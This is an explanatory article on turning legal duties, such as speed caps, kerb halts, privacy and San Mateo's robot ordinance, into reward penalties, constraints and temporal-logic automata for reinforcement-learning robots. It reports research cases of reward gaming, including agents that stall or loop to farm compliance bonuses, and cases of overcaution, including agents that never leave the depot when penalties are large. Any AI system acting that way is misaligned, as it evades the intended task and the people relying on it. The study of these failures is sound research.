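# Encoding legal constraints as reward terms in reinforcement learning for robots operating near the public

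## What does it mean to put a legal duty into a robot's reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. Roboticists use it for behaviour that is hard to program by hand, such as steering through a crowd. They decide what earns reward, and training finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. Anything they leave out of the reward has no influence on the result, so the laws of public places, such as rules about speed on the pavement or filming passers-by, affect what the robot learns only if someone includes them.

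Putting a legal duty into a robot's reward means translating a rule written for people and companies into a number, or an upper limit on a number, that the training process can use. The duty still belongs to whoever the law assigned it to, usually the business that runs the robot. The business uses penalties in training to try to prevent the robot's conduct from putting it in breach, but those penalties have no legal standing.

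### How a robot learns from reward

A delivery robot, for example, might carry a meal along a city pavement from a restaurant to a flat ten minutes away. It is a wheeled box with a locked compartment, cameras on every side, a speaker and a light. Such robots are ordinary enough in parts of California that an August 2026 KQED report mentioned in passing the coolers on wheels that deliver meals in San José.

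The robot's software divides the trip into short time steps, say one a second. The state at each step includes the robot's position and speed, where the pedestrians are and which way they are walking, and whether the crossing light is green. The robot takes an action, such as braking, turning or sounding the speaker. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance, since nobody controls the pedestrians. The robot also receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the learned function that picks the action, now usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into movement commands. An episode is one complete run of the task, from the restaurant's door to the customer's.

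Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, a position paper on learning under legal rules, sets this out in the field's standard form, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a distribution over starting states, a set of actions A, the probability T(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the robot got there. Training searches for the policy π* with the highest expected total:

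π* = argmax over π of E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | π ]

The E stands for an average over the possible random outcomes. The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99 and one step a second, a reward ten minutes away counts for about a quarter of one per cent of its full value, so the delivery would barely affect the first moves of the trip. At 0.999 it counts for about 55 per cent. In a task with a fixed end, γ can be 1. The choice of γ matters for legal rules because penalties are discounted too. If a breach is detected long after the act that caused it, the penalty may do little to discourage that act.

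A real robot never has the full state. Its cameras miss the child behind the parked van, and no sensor can detect whether a passer-by has agreed to filming. The partially observable Markov decision process extends the formalism to such cases by having the robot's policy select each action from the history of what the robot has observed and done. Ashton also wants that history because whether an act is lawful often depends on what came before it, so even a robot that could observe the full state would need a memory. For example, if a robot has to announce itself before approaching someone, it must record whether it has done so.

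Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The program runs many episodes and adjusts the network so that actions which led to higher total reward become more likely. An early policy would run into people on a real pavement, so engineers usually do most of the training in a simulator, a program that imitates the street, the robot's body and the pedestrians. Collisions there hurt no one, and many copies of the robot can train at once. Afterwards the engineers load the network onto the physical robot, a step they call sim-to-real transfer. To help the policy work on the real street, they commonly vary the simulator's friction, sensor noise and lighting from episode to episode, hoping that real conditions will fall within the simulated range.

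Ashton worries that a simulator may misrepresent the street, and that a policy trained in it may then behave badly outside. The alternative is to let the robot learn in the street, very carefully, with a human overseer ready to take over. That works only where the task is simple and slow enough for a person to step in. It would fail for automated trading, which is Ashton's example, but a robot moving at walking pace is a better candidate.

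Another difficulty is specific to law. When a simulated robot hits a wall, it stops, so the physical mistake is visible without extra programming. As Ashton observes, a policy that breaks the law may not look wrong in this way. If the robot films a simulated pedestrian without giving notice, the pedestrian walks on as before unless a programmer has built notice into the simulation.

### What a delivery reward leaves out

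Suppose engineers give a robot 100 points for completing a delivery and subtract 0.1 point for every second it takes, with no discounting. A ten-minute trip then scores 100 − 60 = 40. On one such trip, a wheelchair user in the road is heading for the same kerb ramp as the robot. The robot finishes with 38 points if it waits 20 seconds for her to come up, but 40 if it takes the ramp first and leaves her among the cars. The reward therefore favours going first, and more training does not help because it only makes the policy better at finding ways like this to save time.

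Legal duties differ in how they affect this score, if at all. Pausing to announce that the cameras are running takes time and loses a point or two, as does asking a man to step aside when the robot could nudge past his leg, so the plain reward discourages giving notice and asking permission to touch. A limit on tracking people can interfere with the task more directly. A robot that follows one pedestrian closely with its cameras may predict her path better and brake less, so the reward may well encourage tracking. The score is the same whether the robot deletes its video that evening or keeps it forever, so the reward gives it no incentive to do either.

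### Three places to put a rule

San Francisco passed a law in 2017 that limits delivery robots to 3 mph (about 1.34 metres per second) and requires them to have a human monitor, as AgriTechTomorrow reported in *San Francisco to robots* (2017).

The engineers can write the speed cap into the reward as a penalty, subtracting points for every second the robot spends above 1.34 metres per second. Training then balances the lost points against the time saved. The engineers can instead count those seconds separately, as a cost, and train for the highest reward among policies whose expected cost stays under a fixed limit. This method is called a constrained Markov decision process. Or they can impose the cap as a hard constraint outside the policy, using a shield, which sits between the policy and the motors and blocks or replaces any command that would take the robot over the cap.

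If C is 1 in each second of speeding and 0 otherwise, the penalty method maximises E[Σ(R − λC)], where λ is the penalty for each second of speeding. The budget method maximises E[ΣR] on condition that E[ΣC] ≤ d, where d is the budget. The penalty method combines reward and speeding into one total, and an engineer who looks only at that total cannot tell a slow lawful robot from a fast unlawful one. The budget method keeps the count of speeding separate but limits only its average, so a budget of two seconds a trip permits one trip with twenty seconds of speeding if nine others have none. The robot can also speed while it is learning, which Ashton counts as a drawback of the budget method anywhere but in a simulator. A shield can work during training too, by filtering the actions available to the learner.

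### Encode, determine, constrain

A speed cap makes encoding a legal duty look easier than it is, because legislators already wrote the cap as an inequality. Ashton points out that safe reinforcement learning research has concentrated on restrictions of this type, which simple algebra can express. For law in general, Ashton divides the work into three tasks.

Encoding a law means putting it into a form that a machine can interpret. The speed cap can be encoded in one line as speed ≤ 1.34 whenever the robot is on the pavement. But according to AgriTechTomorrow, the San Francisco supervisors who wanted the law also meant to prevent crowding and to protect old people, children and disabled people. "Crowding" has no unit, so somebody must decide whether it means less than a certain width of free pavement, more than a certain number of people within reach of the robot, or something else. Ashton's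 taxonomy of laws runs from simple limits on a system's state to offences that depend on intent, and the harder types need far more expressive encodings than an inequality.

The next step is determination, in which some mechanism must decide whether conduct breaks the encoded rule, either before or after it happens. A wheel sensor is enough to check speed. To check crowding, software must find the people in the camera image, estimate the gap they have left, and report "path blocked" or "path clear". A component that turns sensor data into the facts a rule mentions is called a labelling function. Ashton assumes that such a mapping is available but concedes that it may not be, since the learner may perceive continuous readings while the rule refers to things like "pedestrian" or "blocked". Determination in advance is harder because the mechanism must also predict where the pedestrians will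 be in a few seconds.

Constrained learning, which includes penalties, budgets and shields, comes last. Ashton orders the tasks this way because nobody can judge conduct without an encoded rule, or constrain a policy without knowing which policies are acceptable. Ashton allows that the tasks may be heavily intertwined in practice.

The paper is a position paper with no experiments, and it includes a caveat that it was written by a computer scientist, not a legal practitioner. The ordering does not need an experiment to support it, though. An engineer might skip ahead and subtract 5 points whenever the robot "bothers a pedestrian". Some code has to trigger that penalty, perhaps whenever a person comes within half a metre. That code encodes the law and determines when it has been breached, even if nobody thought of it that way, and no lawyer has looked at it.

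### Duties of the operator, conduct of the robot

A robot cannot itself carry out much of what the law requires of a business that uses robots. An ordinance in San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, is an example. KQED reported that in August 2026 the county's supervisors directed their staff to draft rules for humanoid robots because California had no comprehensive framework for their commercial use. The supervisors advanced the resulting ordinance 4–0 in mid-September, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). It took effect on 29 October 2026. The law firm Jackson Lewis summarises the ordinance in *The Future Is Here! If You Want To Deploy A Commercial Robot* (2026), which the National Law Review also carries.

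A legal duty belongs in the reward only if the robot's actions can change whether the business is in breach. The duty to carry insurance fails this test. Suppose the engineers subtract 50 points from each episode that runs while the insurance has lapsed. Every policy the robot could learn loses the same 50 points, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and training produces the same behavior. If the engineers instead subtract points for each second of the episode, the penalty becomes harmful, because it adds to the existing time penalty and trains the robot to hurry.

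| Duty under the San Mateo ordinance | Who can carry it | What reaches the robot's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly permit for each robot and each location | Operator | A boundary: the robot stays at its listed location |
| Insurance, battery-safety documents, third-party audits | Operator | Nothing |
| Plan for displaced workers (redeployment, notice with severance, or a county fee) | Operator | Nothing |
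| Trained supervisor on the premises whenever the robot is in a public-facing area | Operator | A precondition: no supervisor, no movement |
| Complaint log, incident reports within five business days, permit records kept for three years after expiry | Operator | At most, a record of events on board |
| Accessible pathways | Operator and robot | Where the robot drives and where it halts |
| Protection of consumers' privacy | Operator and robot | Where the cameras point and what they store |
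| End of operation after a harm | Operator and robot | Detecting the harm, halting, staying halted |

On paper, the shared duties also fall on the business. The pathway rule, for example, requires the permit application to include plans and certifications on the subject. But a robot that parks across a wheelchair ramp can make a truthful certification false, and training can influence where it parks, through a penalty for every second of obstruction or a map of places where it may not stop.

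The ordinance requires the business to immediately cease operating a robot that it knows, or has reason to believe, has harmed a person or an animal or taken part in an incident that threatens public safety. This duty resembles what legal theorists call a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises from the breach of another duty, but it applies after a harm whether or not anyone was at fault. The robot can help the business comply by reporting the contact, so that the business knows, and by halting. Under the delivery reward above, halting forfeits 100 points. An engineer would do better to have a shield cut the drive after any contact than to rely on training to weigh an injury correctly against a delivery.

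Before any of this, someone has to establish whether the ordinance applies. In September, TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) described the proposal as covering robots with lithium-ion batteries and with cameras or sensors, in spaces open to workers or the public. The definition Jackson Lewis gives for the adopted ordinance mentions neither batteries nor cameras. It covers any untethered, at least partly autonomous machine that mimics, replaces or supplements human movement or activity, if the machine operates at an establishment that sells goods or services and serves the public in the unincorporated parts of the county. It excludes fixed-path machines and stationary kiosks. Our delivery robot seems to fall within the definition while it rolls between the tables of a restaurant there, but the definition leaves open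 whether the robot is still covered on the public pavement two streets away.

Section 794 of the San Francisco Public Works Code, *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks*, makes it unlawful to operate such a device on city sidewalks without a permit, and it limits permits to testing. It defines the device as a motorised one that transports items on city sidewalks for commercial purposes, without a human operator on board who physically controls its movements. The operator is responsible for the permit and the human monitor, while the speed cap constrains the robot's behaviour at every step. The section excludes streets and highways under the exclusive jurisdiction of the city's transport agency, so it stops applying when a robot leaves the pavement to cross such a street and applies again when the robot reaches the other side. An encoding of the rule therefore needs a labelling function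 that can tell pavement from carriageway.

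## How does a legal text become a test that a learning robot can be scored on?

Suppose a city adopts this byelaw: "A delivery device that reaches a kerb shall halt before it enters the carriageway." A test for breach has to cover what the robot did in the seconds before it entered the carriageway, because its position and speed at the moment of entry may be the same whether or not it stopped first. Cameras that can tell pavement from carriageway are therefore not enough to score the robot. Some laws need tests that cover much more.

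### What each kind of law requires of the learner

Ashton's taxonomy has six types of law. The easiest for a learner is a simple state restriction, such as the 3 mph cap, because the robot needs only its current speed and perhaps a short prediction of where the next command will take it. These restrictions can still depend on context. Ashton notes that a solid line down the middle of a road normally prohibits overtaking, but may not when a stationary vehicle is blocking the way.

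A caused-state law, such as a rule against obstructing kerb ramps, prohibits causing a particular state. A parked van may already block the ramp when the robot arrives, and the robot should lose points only for an obstruction it causes. Telling the two apart requires a causal model, which predicts how the scene would have differed if the robot had acted otherwise. Research on physical safety has had little use for this distinction. In Ashton's example, a drone should not be over a volcano, whether it flew there or the wind blew it there.

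The kerb byelaw is an action-sequence law, which restricts conduct whether or not the conduct has any lasting effect. Ashton's example is the British offence of careless driving. A learner subject to such a law needs memory, which engineers can supply by adding a state variable that records whether the prohibited sequence has occurred. Ashton warns that a large number of these laws would make the set of possible states grow.

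Mixed laws combine conduct with a result, as in causing death by careless driving. A similar law for pavement robots might prohibit injuring someone by taking a blind corner at full speed. The robot would have to remember how it approached the corner, and a court would want to know whether that approach caused the injury.

Inchoate offences, such as attempted murder, cover conduct that may lead to a prohibited state, even if that state never comes about. A city might prohibit robots from starting to cross a road when they will probably still be on it as the lights change. A robot would break that rule by setting off, even if the traffic waited for it. To obey, it must predict the scene several seconds ahead, including its own later actions, so Ashton's legality test for these offences takes the robot's policy as an input.

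The hardest laws to turn into tests are those that depend on intent. A robot that stays three metres behind a woman for two streets may be delivering to her neighbour, or it may be following her to keep her in view, and a law against following people to watch them would cover only the second case. Under Ashton's definition, a learner directly intends a state if its action foreseeably causes that state and the learner aims at or desires it. The learner's estimates of how much reward each state will lead to are some evidence of what it desires. Foresight is harder to establish because many learners never predict outcomes, but Ashton thinks a test of what an outside judge could have foreseen is still workable.

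The logics that researchers have connected to robot rewards can express sequences and deadlines but have no symbol for causation or intent. An engineer who needs to represent either one must build it into a label, such as "robot obstructed ramp", which moves the legal judgement into the labelling function.

### Duties and deadlines as formulas

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. In its notation, O(α|β) means that α is obligatory when β holds. A prohibition, F(α|β), is an obligation not to do α, written O(¬α|β). Permission has several meanings in law, but *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses permissions only as exceptions to a duty that would otherwise apply.

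Many duties also apply over a period of time. Maintenance and achievement obligations both begin at a trigger and have a deadline. A maintenance obligation requires the robot to keep something true until the deadline, while an achievement obligation requires the robot to make it true at least once before then. A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect when the robot has broken another duty.

Researchers handle time with linear temporal logic, which describes how facts change over a sequence of moments. A trace lists the labels that are true at each step of one episode. LTLf, the version of the logic for finite traces, suits robots whose episodes end. The formula ◇φ means that φ is true at some step, and □φ means that φ is true at every step. The formula φ U ψ means that ψ is true at some step and φ is true at every step before that.

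These formulas can describe what happens but not what ought to happen. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treat this limit as well known in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025). They work around it by writing down the conditions under which a duty counts as broken, called the violation specification, and attaching a penalty. The idea comes from the logician A. R. Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as a claim that failing to do something brings a sanction. If a formula for compliance already exists, the engineer can negate it to get the violation specification. For example, "whenever β, then α" is written □(β → α), and its negation is ◇(β ∧ ¬α), which means that at some step β holds and α does not.

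| Kind of duty | Pavement example | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation without a deadline | On the pavement, keep to the speed cap | ◇(pavement ∧ ¬within_cap) |
| Maintenance | From sunset to sunrise, keep the light on | ◇(sunset ∧ (¬sunrise U ¬light_on)) |
| Achievement | After reaching a kerb, halt before entering the road | ◇(reach_kerb ∧ (¬halted U road)) |
| Prohibition | Do not be on the road while the crossing light is red | ◇(road ∧ red) |
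| Contrary-to-duty | If on the road at red, keep moving | ◇(road ∧ red ∧ ¬moving) |

### The kerb byelaw, from formula to penalty

The score depends on how the engineer defines "reaches". Suppose the label reach_kerb is true whenever the robot is within half a metre of the edge. If a robot halts there and then sets off again, the label is still true while it moves through the remaining distance. The robot then enters the road, so the formula records a breach even though the robot stopped. To prevent this, the label must be true only in the step when the robot first comes within half a metre of the edge.

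Software then compiles the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as each new set of labels arrives. The kerb byelaw needs three states:

- In "clear", no duty is pending. If the robot reaches a kerb without halting, the automaton moves to "pending".
- In "pending", the robot still owes a halt. If it halts, the automaton goes back to "clear". If it enters the road first, the automaton moves to "breached".
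- In "breached", the formula has come true, and the robot pays the penalty.

The engineer adds the automaton's current state to the robot's own state. This is the extra variable that Ashton described, except that the formula now determines when it changes. With r as the penalty, the reward for each step becomes

R′ = R(s, a) − r if the step takes the automaton into "breached", and R(s, a) otherwise.

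The addition matters, for example, in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state and corrects the estimate after each step. Suppose a halt takes the delivery robot three seconds, which loses it 0.3 points, and the penalty is 5 points. Without the automaton, the action "roll on to the road" has one estimate for a given position and speed. The action loses nothing on trips where the robot has just halted and 5 points on trips where it hasn't. The estimate settles between the two, and at the kerb the robot cannot tell which case it is in. With the automaton's state included, rolling on from "pending" loses 5 points, halting first loses 0.3, and rolling on from "clear" loses nothing, so the best policy is to halt once and then go.

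Q-learning and similar algorithms rely on the Markov assumption, which a reward that depends on history violates. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) builds on an earlier proof to show that adding the automaton's states to the problem makes it an ordinary Markov decision process, and that a best policy for this process corresponds to a best policy for the original problem. Engineers can therefore use the ordinary algorithms unchanged. The robot doesn't need to know the formula or the automaton's rules in advance, as long as it receives the automaton's current state and the resulting rewards.

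Tracking ten byelaws with three automaton states each multiplies the number of possible situations by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which is far too many for an algorithm that stores a separate estimate for each situation. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler's *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026) instead feeds the automaton states into a neural network. Each state is one input, set to 1 when it is current and 0 otherwise, so the ten byelaws add only thirty inputs. The network still has to learn what to do in the combinations of states, and the paper tests whether it can in the video game Pac-Man.

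### Why rewarding obedience makes a robot stall

De Giacomo and colleagues named their technique the restraining bolt, after the *Star Wars* device that keeps droids obedient. The bolt has its own labels, separate from the robot's sensor readings. In their example, a robot serves drinks at a party and must not give alcohol to minors, but only the bolt has access to each guest's age. The bolt's designers need to know only the rough scale of the robot's existing rewards, so in principle a city could write one without knowing how a manufacturer's robot represents the street. The robot can still learn only from what it observes, so rewards could not teach it whom to refuse if nothing in its own readings varied with age.

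The original bolt gives a bonus when a formula holds, and Neufeld and colleagues showed in 2024 that this backfires when the formula describes compliance with a conditional duty. A robot that never reaches a kerb complies with the kerb byelaw. Suppose the bolt gives 1 point for every second without a breach. A robot parked outside the restaurant earns that point and loses 0.1 for the time, a net gain of 0.9 a second. With no discounting, the best policy is to delay the delivery for as long as the episode allows.

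Adjusting the bonus may not help. Neufeld and colleagues describe a small game in which a merchant earns 50 points for each piece of ore or wood gathered and 100 for each one delivered to a market. A rule prohibits taking wood from trees. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus must exceed about 103 points a step to make obeying the rule worth more than taking the wood. But it must stay below about 60, or the merchant does better by staying in an area full of bandits and collecting the bonus for each failed attempt to escape until the episode ends. No bonus meets both conditions at this discount factor. A different discount factor might allow one, but the engineers may already have tuned it for the main task. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in such cycles in their experiments.

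The problem arises because the formula treats a duty that is not yet in force as fulfilled. *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) describes an earlier scheme for robots that avoids this by classifying each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral. A norm such as "get the goods before paying" is neutral until the buyer does something relevant. A reward based on this distinction can be zero while the norm is neutral.

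Engineers could also give the bonus once, at the end of the episode, which De Giacomo and colleagues' framework permits. The robot would then gain no extra reward by waiting. But if it rolled over the first kerb without stopping, it would already have lost its bonus for a clean record and would have no reason to stop at the second.

### Penalising the breach

The 2024 solution, the normative restraining bolt, attaches a negative reward to the violation specification. A parked robot now gets no reward for compliance and is still penalised for the time that passes, so stalling no longer increases its total reward.

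A violation specification begins with ◇, "at some step", so once it has come true it stays true for the rest of the episode. An automaton that followed the formula strictly would therefore remain in "breached" and penalise the robot for every second after the first offence, whatever the robot did next. Neufeld and colleagues avoid this by resetting the automaton after each penalty. For the kerb byelaw, it returns to its starting state, ready for the next kerb. For a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the breach, since the duty still applies. A robot with its light off for ten seconds after sunset is penalised ten times, and the penalties stop when it switches the light back on.

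The reset mattered for contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues trained the merchant under two norms: stay out of dangerous areas (penalty 5), and if attacked in one, hand over the goods rather than fight (penalty 120). The map forced the merchant through one dangerous area but let it avoid a second. It handed over its goods in the first and went around the second, although the route through offered more resources. Without the reset, they note, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second area, because it would incur the penalty either way. The secondary duty has the larger penalty, presumably because obeying it means giving up the goods. They found both numbers by trial and error.

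The two duties need separate penalties. If an engineer joins them into one formula with "and", breaking the main duty makes the whole formula false, and nothing the robot does afterwards can make it true again. A pavement robot already on the road at a red light would then lose the same amount whether it cleared the road or stopped in the middle. With a separate penalty for stopping, it would lose less by clearing the road.

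An engineer can encode an exception to a rule as a reward that cancels the rule's penalty. Suppose one rule deducts r points for each second the robot is on the road, and another permits it to be there at a green crossing. The engineer adds a specification, ◇(road ∧ green), that gives back r points. The merchant game included an exception of this type to its ban on taking wood, for merchants who had none, and the merchant took wood exactly once. The reward has to equal the penalty. If it were larger, the robot would gain points by lingering on green crossings.

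In the 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues build the reset into the definition of the learning problem and treat each norm as a separate objective. This lets them prove that a policy that is best for every norm at once also minimises the discounted count of violations of each. Such a policy may not exist, since obeying one norm can require breaking another. Discounting also weakens the guarantee because it gives less weight to breaches later in the trip, though they are no less serious under the law.

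### Using a theorem prover to decide when to penalise

An earlier method, presented in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), uses a theorem prover, software designed for logical reasoning, to check at each step whether the rules prohibit the robot's chosen action. If they do, the robot receives a penalty. The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, where "defeasible" means that a conclusion holds unless something defeats it. A strict rule has no exceptions, a defeasible rule normally applies, and a defeater can block a defeasible rule but cannot establish a conclusion itself. In Neufeld's example, a rule bans proceeding at a red light, and a permission to turn right if it is safe acts as a defeater.

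The logic also has rules for definitions, known as constitutive norms, which state that one thing counts as another. Turning right counts as proceeding, for instance, and moving within a metre of another object might count as unsafe. An engineer could write, for example, that leaving less than a metre of free pavement counts as "crowding", and add further cases later without changing the prohibition itself. The temporal-logic method usually puts such definitions in the code of the labelling function, where a lawyer is less likely to find them.

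Neufeld tested the method on a small version of Pac-Man, with one ghost on a grid of five squares by three. The only duty was to be "benevolent". Two definitions specified that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and that eating a person counts as not benevolent. An agent trained without the duty ate an average of 0.851 ghosts a game. One trained with it ate 0.142, which was still well short of full compliance. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat blue ghosts, the average returned to 0.851. This change required retraining the agent but left the definitions as they were.

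The prover handles deadlines poorly because it considers only the current state and the chosen action. It can apply the kerb byelaw only if some other component keeps a label such as "has halted since reaching the kerb". Neufeld acknowledges that contrary-to-duty obligations also caused trouble. Suppose a robot at a red light can wait, cross briskly or dawdle across. It ought to wait, and if it does not wait, it ought to cross briskly. Because the robot can take only one action at a time, the duty to wait strictly implies a ban on both alternatives, and this strict ban defeats the defeasible duty to cross briskly. The robot therefore receives the same penalty for crossing briskly as for dawdling. Neufeld's doctoral dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), adds a variant that counts violations.

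When two duties conflict and the higher-ranking rule defeats the lower one, the prover treats the winning action as fully compliant. That seems right in Neufeld's example of a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child. But it seems wrong when a robot's own earlier choices created the conflict, because the robot then has no incentive to avoid creating the same conflict again.

The prover must also run at every training step, often millions of times, whereas an automaton only looks up its next state in a table. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues gave avoiding these repeated prover calls as an advantage of the normative bolt.

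*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) notes that other deontic logics, based on preferences between outcomes, handle contrary-to-duty obligations elegantly but have difficulty with factual detachment, which means deriving an actual duty from a conditional one once the facts are known. That would be a serious defect in a reward function, which has to determine every second whether a duty is in force. The paper's framework gives each norm a weight and chooses the decision with the least total violation, which is close to adding up penalties.

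An engineer may be able to use one logic for legal review and another for training. Neufeld's dissertation includes a method for generating temporal-logic specifications from certain sets of norms. Where it applies, lawyers could check definitions and exceptions in the deontic rules, and the robot could train against formulas derived from them. Someone would still need to decide what "reaches" means in the kerb byelaw.

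## How large must a penalty be, and when is no penalty enough?

The penalties of 5 and 120 in the merchant game came from trial and error, but simple arithmetic narrows the search. A penalty can be too small to change what the robot does, or so large that the robot stops doing its task, and in some cases no size avoids both failures.

### The smallest penalty that changes behaviour

Suppose that breaking a rule gains the robot g points, and that the scorer, meaning the labelling function and the automaton together, catches the breach with probability p. If the penalty is r, the breach is worth g − p·r on average. Training favours obedience only when that figure is negative, so the penalty must satisfy

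r > g/p

The three-second halt at a kerb loses the delivery robot 0.3 points. If the scorer detects every missed halt, any penalty above 0.3 points is enough. If it detects three in ten, the penalty must exceed 1 point. Economists use the same calculation for crime. *Rational Choice and the Economic Analysis of Law* (1994) defines the expected cost of an offence as the probability of detection, apprehension and conviction multiplied by the money value of the punishment.

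A simulator can detect breaches more reliably than a police force because it holds the exact position of every simulated pedestrian. The probability of detection, p, can therefore be close to 1 for rules about distance and speed. It is lower when the labels come from camera images, and it is zero for any breach that nobody wrote a label for, in which case no penalty has any effect, however large.

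The gain also varies. Three seconds are usually worth 0.3 points, but if the customer cancels late orders, three seconds may decide whether the robot earns any points for the trip. If a completed delivery is worth 10 points after deductions for time, g is 10 at that kerb, and with p at 0.3 the penalty must exceed 33. An engineer who sets the penalty from the average gain may get a robot that halts at most kerbs but rolls over them without stopping when it is running late.

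The break-even rule fits some recent results. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources for points. One rule banned killing harmless creatures such as cows, an easy source of food worth about 2.5 points a kill. Agents with no penalty killed at least one such creature in 95 per cent of episodes. A penalty of about 1 point a kill, below the break-even point, reduced that only to 76 per cent, while a penalty of 10 points reduced it to about 1 per cent.

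### The penalty that keeps the robot in the depot

A robot that goes out cannot avoid every violation. For example, a child may run out from behind a parked van and come closer than the rule allows before the robot can brake. Suppose one outing in a hundred includes such a violation and the scorer always catches it. If the penalty is r points, going out is worth 10 − 0.01r on average, and staying in the depot is worth 0. Once the penalty exceeds 1,000 points, the best policy is never to leave the depot.

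If the scorer catches every breach, even the late robot at the kerb needs a penalty of only just over 10 points, far below the ceiling of 1,000. False alarms lower that ceiling. A ten-minute trip has 600 one-second steps, so a scorer that wrongly reports a breach once in every thousand steps will penalise a law-abiding robot an average of 0.6 times a trip. The ceiling then falls to 10/0.6, or about 17 points. If the same scorer catches only one in ten real breaches, and a breach saves 2 points of time, the penalty must exceed 20 points to deter it. But a penalty above 17 points makes a lawful trip not worth making, so no penalty will get the robot to deliver lawfully, and the only remedy is a better scorer.

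A designer could avoid choosing a penalty size by ranking the duty above the task. The robot keeps separate estimates of future reward and future violations, considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and uses reward to choose among those. Neufeld proved in 2022 that the size of the penalty then makes no difference, since doubling it doubles every estimate of violations and leaves their order unchanged. Neufeld also relied on an earlier theorem about the more usual method, which adds the two estimates together. Under that theorem, if some policy minimizes violations from every starting point, a large enough weight on violations will make training prefer such a policy. Both results are sound, but our robot commits the fewest violations by staying in the depot.

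Ranking the duty first does not make a learner perfect either. Neufeld's small Pac-Man agent still ate 0.142 ghosts a game, whether the estimates were added together or compliance was ranked first. A bigger penalty could not have removed the remaining violations, because the ranking already gave compliance absolute priority.

In their 2026 paper, Neufeld and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to argue against strict priority. If avoiding collisions outranks everything else, and a parked car has no chance of colliding, the car will stay in the garage and ignore its passenger, however small the risk on the road. The agent will also give up any amount of compliance with lower-ranking duties for the slightest gain on the top one.

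### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

That paper replaces strict priority with a search. It tries many combinations of penalties and keeps the one whose policy gets the best grade under a formula chosen beforehand. The grade is the average game score, as a share of the maximum, plus a weighted compliance figure for each norm. The compliance figure is 1 if the agent never breaks the norm, and its weight is b raised to the norm's rank. The paper sets b to 10, so a norm of rank one counts ten times as much as the game score and a norm of rank two counts a hundred times as much. A large enough b would restore strict priority, but at 10, a big improvement on a less important norm can outweigh a slight loss on a more important one.

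The maze held 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets, which temporarily make the ghosts edible. Eating a ghost earned 200 points. The six rule sets combined a ban on eating ghosts, a permission to eat the blue one, a duty to eat a ghost before the score reached 100, and a duty to give up a turn after eating one. For each rule set, the search tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 and trained five policies per combination. The longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, so a full search with runs of that length would take about 2,500 core-hours. The search is still more practical than the exact method from 2025, which needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory to find the weights for two norms in a much smaller world.

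The researchers used two standard learning algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate the value of each action with a neural network, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps. Before any norms applied, agents ate about 3.7 ghosts a game and missed the deadline for eating one in 65 to 73 per cent of games. The table shows average violations per game after training with the penalties found in the search.

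| Rules in force | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Eat no ghosts | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Eat no ghosts except the blue one | 0.053 | 0.024 |
| Eat a ghost before scoring 100 | 0.121 | 0.056 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before scoring 100 | deadline 0.406, ban 0.093 | deadline 0.036, ban 1.032 |
| The same, with the blue ghost permitted | deadline 0.173, ban 0.206 | deadline 0.048, ban 0.400 |
| Eat none, eat one before 100, give up a turn after eating | deadline 0.119, ban 0.860, turn 0 | deadline 0.033, ban 1.099, turn 0.003 |

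For the plain ban, the search selected a penalty of 1,637 points, about eight times the value of a ghost. Violations stopped falling well before the penalty reached the top of its range, so its exact size matters little once it is high enough. The average score fell by more than 40 per cent, from around 1,490 to between 840 and 870.

In the fourth row the rules conflict, so no penalties can bring both counts to zero, and they determine only which rule the agent breaks. The deadline ranked higher, so the right behaviour was to eat exactly one ghost, and PPO came close with an average of 1.03. DQN, trained with the same penalties, mostly avoided the ghosts and missed the deadline in two games out of five. It won 18 per cent of its games, against 82 per cent for PPO. The search had tuned those penalties with PPO. A company that changes its training algorithm therefore can't assume that its old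 penalties still work, even if the rules and the robot stay the same.

The fifth row contains no real conflict, since eating the blue ghost satisfies every requirement. The search did not find the best penalties for this case. With an alternative set of penalties, DQN missed the deadline in 8 per cent of games instead of 17 and violated the ban 0.05 times a game instead of 0.21, though its score was slightly lower. The researchers also tested the choice of b on this rule set. Raising b slightly improved compliance with the deadline but made compliance with the ban much worse, which is the fault they had predicted for strict priority.

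A pavement robot will meet conflicts like these when it must wait at a red light but the only place to wait is a kerb ramp it must keep clear. In Pac-Man, a search found workable penalties for three interacting norms when the labels were perfect. When the agents learned from images of the game, they failed to learn good policies for three of the six rule sets, even though the labels still came straight from the game. All three of those rule sets had conflicting or interacting duties.

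### Letting training set the penalty

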